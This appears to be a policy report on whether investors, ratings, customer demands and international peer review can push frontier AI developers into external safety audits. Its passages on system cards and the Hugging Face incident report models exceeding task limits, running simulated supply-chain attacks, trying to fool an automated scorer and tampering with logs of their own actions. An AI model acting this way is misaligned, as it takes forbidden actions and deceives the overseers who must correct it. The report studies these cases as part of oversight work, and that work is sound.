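A US company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risk warnings take up 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, and cover catastrophic harm, rogue agents and lost jobs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus includes these harms only where they might become a cost to Anthropic.

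The warnings also protect the company, because an investor who has read that AI might cause a catastrophe will struggle to argue later that Anthropic hid the danger. Warnings cost much less than an audit, but investors cannot learn from them whether the company's safeguards work.

Shareholders who want an audit could not force Anthropic to accept one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. A single special share, held by the founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so the founders could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The same arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to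 skip reviews and release models sooner.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic will accept the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September, but will slow its work only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic made both commitments before it had any public shareholders, so they are not evidence of stock market pressure.

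Some investors may see Anthropic's caution as a drawback. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would value the shares less because of this status. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026), the prospectus warns that the company's positions on safety could bring political backlash, including worse treatment in government contracts.

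Delaware law allows a public benefit corporation to require periodic third-party certification in its charter or bylaws, and a safety audit could be part of that certification. If the company is listed, shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock can also sue it for failing to properly balance their financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of people it affects, but people injured by a model cannot bring this claim unless they own shares.

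### Shareholder proposals

Federal Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder who has held at least $2,000 of a listed company's stock for three years put a proposal to a shareholder vote. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it, though directors who do so risk losing votes when they stand for re-election.

Shareholder proposals on AI are becoming more common but receiving less support. Glass Lewis, which advises investors how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

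Alphabet insiders hold nearly all of a class of shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that all of those shares were voted with the board.

| Proposal | Meeting | Official support | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used to train AI | June 2026 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
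| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | June 2026 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | June 2026 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | June 2026 | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on use of data for AI | 2026 | 10.2% | No estimate |
| Amazon: report on AI data centres and climate targets | 2026 | 18.4% | No ten-vote shares |
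| Microsoft: report on oversight of AI data | December 2025 | 13.4% | No ten-vote shares |
| Microsoft: report on human rights checks | December 2025 | 26.3% | No ten-vote shares |

Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, and founder control at Meta is 60.8%, so a proposal that the founders oppose cannot pass at either company. But founder control does not explain why support is so low. Alphabet's AI proposals would all have failed even without the ten-vote shares. Microsoft has no such shares, and a similar data proposal there received only 13.4% support, according to the company's published results. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

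Support was higher in 2024, when a proposal for a report on the risks of generative AI won the votes of 53.6% of Meta's independent shareholders and 45.7% of Alphabet's, according to Open MIC's *AI misinformation and disinformation*, which comes from the campaign behind the proposal. The official figures were 17% and 18%. The pension provider PensionBee found that 68% of the customers it surveyed supported the same proposal, according to FF News. This suggests that savers may care more about AI risks than the fund managers who vote on their behalf.

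None of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026, or the six at Microsoft in 2025, asked for outside tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. The nearest proposal, recorded by ICCR, a coalition of mainly faith-based investors, asks Alphabet's board to commission a third-party assessment of what more the company could do about false claims from generative AI. Deccan Herald's *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* criticises such proposals because Alphabet would commission the reports itself. An assessor chosen and paid by Alphabet could still be useful, but only if the proposal also specified the assessor's access and required publication.

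Alphabet created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, more likely because of a lawsuit than because of the audit committee proposal. Earlier that year, it had agreed to create such a committee, and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, to settle a case that shareholders had brought over its antitrust record. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with the only visible effect on the company, because Alphabet had created the committee and cited it when opposing the proposal.

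Shareholder proposals are also becoming easier for companies to exclude. SEC staff used to advise whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot, but largely stopped for the 2026 season. The number of proposals at US companies fell from 951 to about 789, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). None of the seven proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote, compared with four of twelve a year earlier.

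Mr. CorpGov (2026) reports in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* that the SEC has since proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The company's shareholders will vote again on the human rights report on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the 56 investors behind the proposal hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as last year's group held.

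### Lawsuits over misleading statements

US law is strictest about what a company tells investors in a prospectus. If an important statement is false, the company can owe damages even if it believed it. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks have a reason to want an outside opinion on safety claims. But a reviewer who agrees to be named in the prospectus as an expert can become liable too, and may respond by charging more or writing a more cautious report.

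For statements made elsewhere, investors usually have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Courts tend to dismiss complaints about vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously. A claim that outsiders tested every new model is much easier to prove false. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. The threat of a lawsuit encourages a developer to describe its reviews accurately, but also to say as little about them as possible.

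Boeing's investors won reforms, but only after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Shareholders also sued its directors over their oversight. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

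The board committees that the White House Accord calls for could make it easier to bring similar suits against AI developers, because directors who receive an auditor's warning and do nothing cannot later claim ignorance. That should make directors act on a critical report, but it may also make managers more eager to hire an auditor who will not criticize the company.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has largely prevented investors from applying pressure through lawsuits. Its rules require private arbitration of investors' claims under certain conditions and forbid class actions, in which many small shareholders sue together. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes the package as among the most comprehensive that a major newly listed company has adopted. A shareholder who wants to sue the directors on the company's behalf must own 3% of its stock. Bloomberg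 Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* calculates that this stake would cost about $37 billion. By comparison, Delaware requires a $2 million stake for a suit over Anthropic's public benefit duty.

### How financial audits became compulsory

Financial audits are the most encouraging precedent for investor pressure, because many companies paid for them before any federal law required them. According to the economist George Benston, independent accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94% in 1934. Lenders and shareholders could not check a distant company's books themselves, so a company that refused an audit could expect to pay more to raise capital.

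The 1926 figure is the better evidence of voluntary demand, because some of the later increase may reflect a new exchange rule or expected regulation. In January 1933 the exchange announced that companies applying to list from July would need independently audited accounts, and Congress passed the first federal securities law that May.

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 extended audits to companies that had resisted them and to many that were not on the exchange. They also let investors sue over false accounts and gave a federal agency power over what the accounts had to contain. The agency's power mattered because a voluntary audit could leave out information investors wanted. By Benston's count, more than a third of the listed companies he studied did not disclose their sales before the 1934 law. He doubted that the law had helped investors much, but other economists disputed his conclusion.

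Compulsory audits did not guarantee a thorough examination either. In 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented millions of dollars of inventory in its warehouses. Its auditors had approved the accounts without checking that the goods existed. The profession then made physical inventory checks a standard part of audits. AI auditors might similarly have to test models instead of reading about them.

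An exchange could in principle apply the 1933 rule to AI by refusing to list a frontier developer without an annual safety audit. It would now need the SEC's approval, which became harder to get in December 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule on disclosing the diversity of company boards because it was too remote from the purposes of the securities laws. A safety audit is easier to justify as protecting investors, at least where an accident could ruin the company, but opponents would probably raise the same objection. An exchange would also worry that developers might list with a competitor.

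The precedent has a more basic weakness. Investors had a strong reason to pay for audits because false accounts hurt those who relied on them, but many of the people an unsafe model could hurt own no shares in its developer.

### Which investors gain from a thorough review

If investors cared a great deal about safety failures, share prices should fall when developers disclose them. The 2026 break-ins are a poor test of this because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded when it disclosed its own. Google and Meta had listed shares, but most of their value comes from advertising and other businesses. If the share price of a company worth $4 trillion normally moves by 1.5% in a day, the company's value changes by $60 billion. An incident that investors expected to cost $6 billion would be hard to distinguish from that normal movement.

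Investors react when they think a developer is falling behind. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Investors were judging Google's ability to compete, so the loss would have encouraged the company to improve its product more than to invite safety reviewers.

Whether a thorough review pays for an investor also depends on what else the investor owns. In the earlier example, delay accounted for $70 million of the review's $105 million cost. Suppose $50 million of that $70 million becomes profit for listed competitors, and the review cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the developer's shareholders $10 billion and the shareholders of other listed companies $40 billion. All these figures are invented.

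| | Shareholders who own only the developer | Shareholders who own every listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Accident losses avoided | $50m | $250m |
| Cost of the review | $105m | $55m |
| **Net result** | **$55m loss** | **$195m gain** |

Diversified shareholders gain from external safety review even if it delays a developer, because they also own the companies that an accident would damage and the competitors that benefit from the delay. Large index funds, which own a little of almost everything, are in roughly this position, so in theory they should be asking every frontier developer for thorough reviews.

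Managers of funds that own shares in every company have little reason to press for external review. In the example, a fund with 5% of every company would gain $9.75 million from the review, but the money would belong to its savers. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn less than $5,000 in extra fees, which would not pay for a campaign against even one board. The calculation also leaves out people who own no shares, and the fund would gain less if the delayed developer's customers went to a private company whose shares it cannot buy.

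Founders, unlike index funds, usually hold much of their wealth in one company. An accident could ruin them, which might make them more careful. But they also bear the full loss if the company falls behind, and they may want to be first for reasons other than money. Anthropic's founders have offered to let evaluators in, whereas Meta refused to sign the EU Code. At both companies, outside shareholders who disagree can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders.

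## Reputation: ratings, published reviews and what refusal signals

Customers can take their business elsewhere and engineers can change jobs, even at the several leading developers where shareholders cannot outvote the founders. A developer might accept external review to convince customers and engineers that it is safer than its rivals, and they might hold a refusal against it. AI companies have disclosed inconsistently, although a well-known argument in economics implies that this pressure alone should lead almost every company to disclose.

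### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller might reveal the quality of its product even if no law required it. The argument assumes that the seller can prove quality cheaply, that it can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know it has the proof. The best sellers disclose first, since buyers would otherwise treat them as average. Buyers then expect lower quality from the sellers that stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too.

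Suppose four developers have safety practices worth 90, 70, 50 and 30 to customers. Customers cannot tell apart the developers that disclose nothing about their practices, so they pay each of them the average value for that group.

| Developers still silent | What customers pay each | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 50, 30 | 40 | 10 |
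| 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the end only the worst developer stays silent, and customers know exactly how safe it is. If frontier AI worked this way, nobody would need to require external review, because refusing it would hurt a developer as much as a bad report would.

A costly review stops the process early. If it costs 15, the developers at 90 and 70 still disclose, but the one at 50 stays silent because it would pay 15 to gain only 10. Customers then cannot distinguish it from the developer at 30. If the review costs 35, nobody discloses. Besides the reviewer's fee, a frontier developer faces delay and the risk of leaks.

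Customers may also pay little for safety, because a rare disaster would mostly hurt other people. If they pay only a quarter as much for each point of quality, the gains in the table shrink to 7.5, 5 and 2.5, and no developer would agree to even a review costing 10.

The argument also fails if outsiders do not know whether a review took place. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that a company can hide bad news when investors think it may have no news. Confidential reviews put AI developers in the same position, because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer failed a review or never had one.

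Reviews also differ in depth. If all four developers can pass a shallow review and customers see only the word "reviewed", customers will again pay every developer 60, and the developer at 90 gains nothing by paying for a deeper review.

### How people read silence

Even when a developer's silence is informative, people may not notice it. Suppose review is free, but 60% of customers ignore silence and assume average quality, which is 60. The developer with a quality of 50 earns 50 if it discloses. If it stays silent, it earns 60 from the inattentive customers and 40 from the others, an average of 52, so it has no reason to disclose.

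In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. In theory, the first player should report every number except 1.

The players who knew the secret number reported it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, unless they received repeated feedback on the true numbers. The players who withheld numbers had predicted this fairly accurately, and they withheld more when they expected the guessers to be more credulous.

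Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found something similar with films. In a sample of 1,303 wide releases, films that distributors withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than comparable films, evidently because some moviegoers did not consider why there were no reviews.

People who choose an AI model are probably no better than laboratory participants at interpreting a developer's silence about outside review, because they rarely get the feedback that helped those participants. A customer may use a badly tested model for years without seeing the fault that a reviewer would have found. An article on VoxEU, an economics policy website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI, the simplest way would be to publish a list of developers showing which had no outside review.

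### Outside evaluators in system cards

In early 2024, few outside evaluators saw a frontier model before its release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had recently shared a model with the UK AI Safety Institute, on minimal terms.

Outside testing has become normal at the largest US developers. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) named outside testers for their main model. The index draws on system cards and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

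| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | What testers could use | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters; the model's reasoning if needed | OpenAI must approve findings from before the release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | The model with relevant safety filters off | Google publishes its own summary |
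| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning for the alignment tests | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Not stated | A version without safety training or filters | Not stated |

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 named no outside testers. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

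Outside testers get better access than ordinary users, but two to three weeks is a short time to search for unknown faults. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff were using the model widely, whereas Meta said its outside tests came first. The order matters because models can do damage before release, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. None of the nine companies reported that outsiders had checked its own safety evaluations of its main model, which would be closer to an audit than having outsiders test the model.

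An outside tester named in a system card may not have finished its testing. The UK institute could not verify that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. A customer who saw only the institute's name in the system card might have assumed it had approved the version on sale.

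Later cards also describe external reviews. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has sections on evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that METR's findings on automated AI research were consistent with the company's assessment of low risk.

Some of the published findings are unfavourable. According to the analyst firm Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the UK institute found that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits. In a minority of cases it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on. A card that includes such results is better evidence of honest review than one with only favourable results, though readers still cannot tell what the company left out.

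### What Anthropic's refusal revealed

Anthropic's decision not to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 shows how hard a refusal is to interpret. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs a few weeks earlier. The previous model, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off some safeguards.

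An outsider who knew the disclosure argument might conclude that Anthropic feared another bad result. But Anthropic had also tightened its controls on outside cyber tests after the incident, and only selected US organisations could use the new model. That access restriction is only a partial explanation, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. Anthropic did let another reviewer, METR, examine Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1.

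The public learned of the refusal only because people familiar with it spoke to the Financial Times. Otherwise, readers could easily have missed that the long system card didn't mention the UK institute. According to Ticong, by 10 September neither side had announced an end to the cooperation or said whether the institute would get to test Mythos 5.1 after its release.

### Inviting reviewers after an incident

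After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to study how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff.

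The reviewers, METR and Redwood, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the models could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. The press had mostly described the incident as an attempt to steal the answers. The models had also set out to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI let the reviewers publish this in a 91-page report, which is good evidence that they were free to embarrass the company.

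But OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. The activity that led to the break-in began in May, and OpenAI did not discover its own role until 20 July. The most awkward question for management was why nobody had noticed for a week. OpenAI answered that question itself in a separate report, where it admitted that it had missed early signals.

METR called the data it received an excellent precedent for independent investigations, but it has since asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An invitation after a public scandal is also weak evidence of what a company would do after an incident that nobody else had noticed.

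### The AI Safety Index

A rating lets people compare developers without reading hundreds of pages of system cards. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Each expert judged the companies against absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

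| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

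The results seem to fit the disclosure argument. The five companies that answered the survey average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. Part of this gap is automatic, however, because answering the survey is one of the indicators and graders cannot give credit for practices they do not know about. Z.ai gained almost nothing by admitting in its answers that it had commissioned no outside tests. It scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which did not answer.

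The index's graders relied on public documents and the companies' own answers, so it is not an external safety review. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, which may make a poorly graded company's customers trust the result less. And a single grade combines matters as different as military contracts and watermarking, so a company could stop using outside testers and offset the effect on its grade by improving something else.

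Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. The rating may have encouraged Meta to do so, but the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with no obvious consequence.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to have both staff and outsiders test their systems before release. Other companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, though some of them may have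 had good security that they did not describe.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. On external review, they promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance.

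By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed in Seoul but had not published one 16 months after the deadline. In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. No outsider had confirmed these answers, so OpenAI may have made a more modest claim because its practice was weaker or because it answered more honestly.

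The institute's graders also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

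The retreat did little to lower the companies' ratings. One grader thought that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. A company's reputation depends partly on how it compares with its rivals, and when the leaders all weaken the same promise, customers have no better alternative.

### What business customers ask to see

Business customers have made one kind of outside review routine without any law requiring it. Large companies commonly ask a cloud provider for a SOC 2 report before trusting it with their data. For this report, an independent accountant examines the provider's controls, such as those for security and confidentiality. Providers usually renew the report every year, and those that cannot produce one lose sales. Frontier developers supply these reports, as other software companies do.

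Some customers also look for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside certifier checks the company's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, returns each year, and repeats the full audit every three years. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

These reviews are well scheduled and give developers good reason not to refuse, but their scope is too narrow. Neither requires testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Customers have insisted on checks against harm to themselves, such as a leak of their data. A bank has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the model behind its chatbot could not help a stranger build a weapon.

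Safety ratings may gradually lead buyers to ask vendors a wider range of questions. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the grades to business readers as a vendor governance issue, but warns that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. There is little evidence so far that large customers reject a model because it lacks an external safety review.

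### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried to repair its reputation without outside checks after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. They reported their own progress, and the US programme at first had no outside certification or explicit penalties for members that did not comply.

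Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 US plants, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

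A slower improvement might only mean that members had harder problems to fix. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in 2013 by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Membership raised harmful air pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, however, they found that it cut accidents by about 69%.

The two results can be reconciled because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas neighbours breathe most of the pollution. The programme seems to have helped companies do what already served their interests. A voluntary AI programme might likewise reduce failures that annoy customers but do much less to prevent rare harm to strangers.

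From 2005 the US association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems every three years. Researchers have not settled how much this helped, because emissions were already falling across the industry and the companies willing to accept certification may have differed from those that were not. The auditors also certify only that a company has a proper system for managing its risks, not that its emissions are low.

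### When a favourable review becomes advertising

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme protected the industry's image even while its members' pollution compared badly with that of non-members. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company had typically hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the programme began. Critics of voluntary AI review fear that a favourable report will similarly reassure the public without reducing the danger.

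Published reviews are most likely to mislead customers when a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose that a careful developer has a 60% chance of a favourable review and a careless one has a 30% chance, and that customers initially think either type is equally likely. If each developer has one review and must publish it, a favourable result should raise customers' confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%. If each can commission three separate reviews and publish only the best, the careful developer will have a favourable result to publish 94% of the time and the careless one 66%. A favourable result should then raise confidence only to 59%, but customers who do not know about the unpublished reviews will still be 67% sure.

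Defenders of external review reply that contracts can prevent this by giving reviewers the right to publish and fixing the scope in advance. Both terms are necessary. Without an agreed scope, a company could block tests of its model's hacking ability, leaving the reviewer to publish a truthful report that the model is no help in making biological weapons. Even after a broad review, the company could quote only the most favorable paragraph if the reviewer had no right to publish the rest.

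Current practice falls well short because OpenAI and Google each have the final say over what their own system cards report, and developers can influence a review's scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. That would have helped with GPT-5.5, whose safeguards changed after the UK institute tested them. Another simple remedy appears in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions. Readers therefore do not have to rely on the company's own assurance.

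Even a reviewer with the right to publish may be afraid to use it. The UK institute lost early access to one Anthropic model shortly after reporting the previous model's misconduct. No public evidence shows that the report caused the decision, but a small research group that depends on access might still word its next finding more gently. A contract covering several releases would reduce that fear, because the developer could not drop a critical reviewer before the next model. OpenAI has begun a pilot with METR for longer-term assessments at regular intervals, which could become such an arrangement if METR is allowed to publish its findings.

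## How pressure between states sustains nuclear missions, and whether it can reach AI developers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, can send safety reviewers to a nuclear plant only if the country's government asks for them, just as private AI evaluators need an invitation from the developer. Governments have kept asking for more than 40 years, partly because an accident in one country can contaminate another and their neighbours want reassurance. AI developers have also worried people in other countries, but there are far fewer procedures for turning that worry into a review.

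### How a mission works

The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme for nuclear plants in 1982, soon after the Three Mile Island accident. IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* sets out the procedure:

1. The government writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months before it would like the visit.
2. About a year ahead, IAEA staff spend two to four days at the plant and agree the scope with their hosts. A plant in operation normally has ten areas to cover, including maintenance, radiation protection and accident management.
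3. The plant assesses itself against IAEA safety standards and sends the team background documents. The plant, its owner or the regulator undertakes to pay for the review.
4. Two or three IAEA staff and 10 to 13 outside experts visit for three weeks. They read documents and interview staff, but usually spend more than half the review period watching people work.
5. The team recommends changes where the plant falls short of the standards. The plant and the regulator can comment before the report becomes final.
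6. A smaller team returns for a week about 18 months later to check progress.

For the first 90 days, only the IAEA, the operator and the regulator receive the mission's report. The IAEA then lifts the restriction unless the host country objects. A government therefore has to object to keep a report secret, whereas OpenAI's outside testers need the company's approval to publish what they found before a release.

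By May 2022 the IAEA had carried out 213 OSART missions at 119 plants in 37 countries, along with 156 follow-up visits. That averages fewer than two missions per plant in almost 39 years, so OSART could not replace frequent inspections like those INPO carries out in the United States. Hosts do seem to act on the advice. At 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, the IAEA judged that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 97% of the findings. But the IAEA was assessing its own programme, and hosts that invite and pay for reviewers probably intend to follow their advice.

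The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the regulator instead of the plant. A mission takes about two weeks. Japan's lasted from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the country's regulator posted the report a week after receiving it in May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). Lithuania received a team in May and released the findings in July (VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear inspectorate, *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). Follow-up can take longer than for plants. A team returned to Belgium in March to check what the country had done about findings from 2023 (Dalton, *IAEA Praises Belgium’s Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*, 2026).

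In the year to June 2025, the IAEA conducted six IRRS missions and two IRRS follow-ups, as well as four OSART missions and six OSART follow-ups, according to its *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). One of the IRRS teams reviewed the IAEA's own internal regulator. The agency has begun to offer narrower missions to countries that have completed two full cycles, since reviewers may find little new where nothing important has changed. The EU Code exempts "similarly safe" AI models from outside evaluation for much the same reason.

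### What makes governments ask

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. One result was the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. Every three years its members report on the safety of their civil nuclear plants, send one another written questions and meet in Vienna to discuss the answers.

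The meetings make it harder to ignore a mission, because each country's report has to cover what it has done about earlier reviewers' findings. At the April 2026 meeting, for example, delegates asked Lithuania about its international review missions, according to VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) counts 5,481 written questions, of which only 79 went unanswered. Delegates identified 164 challenges for particular countries and made 57 suggestions.

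Members face no penalty for staying away. Eleven of the 98 members missed the 2026 meeting and 13 sent no report. The missing reports matter less because none of those 13 members runs a nuclear power plant, although China was among those that reported late. Each group of countries also has to agree on its conclusions by consensus, so a country has a say in its own assessment. Peer pressure can do little in a war. One member told the meeting that it could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant, and other members disputed the reporting on Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russian forces seized in 2022.

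Fear among neighbours may help explain which countries request missions most often. France, which has fewer than 20 nuclear power plants, several close to a border, has hosted 34 OSART missions. The United States, which has more than 50 plants, has hosted nine, and India has hosted one. But US operators already inspect one another through INPO, so they have less to learn from a mission, and the French government may simply value the advice.

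Accidents also increase demand for missions. The IAEA reports that countries asked for them more often after March 2011, when a tsunami led to reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

### Closing reactors to join the European Union

Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria were running eight old Soviet-designed reactors between them when they applied to join the EU. In line with a programme the G7 adopted in 1992, Western governments had concluded that upgrading these reactors to Western standards would cost too much. The EU made closing them a condition of membership and wrote the closure dates into the accession treaties. The figures below come from the European Commission's *On the use of financial resources during 2004-2009* (2011).

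| Plant | Reactors closed | Shutdown dates | EU aid planned for 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 | €1,332m |
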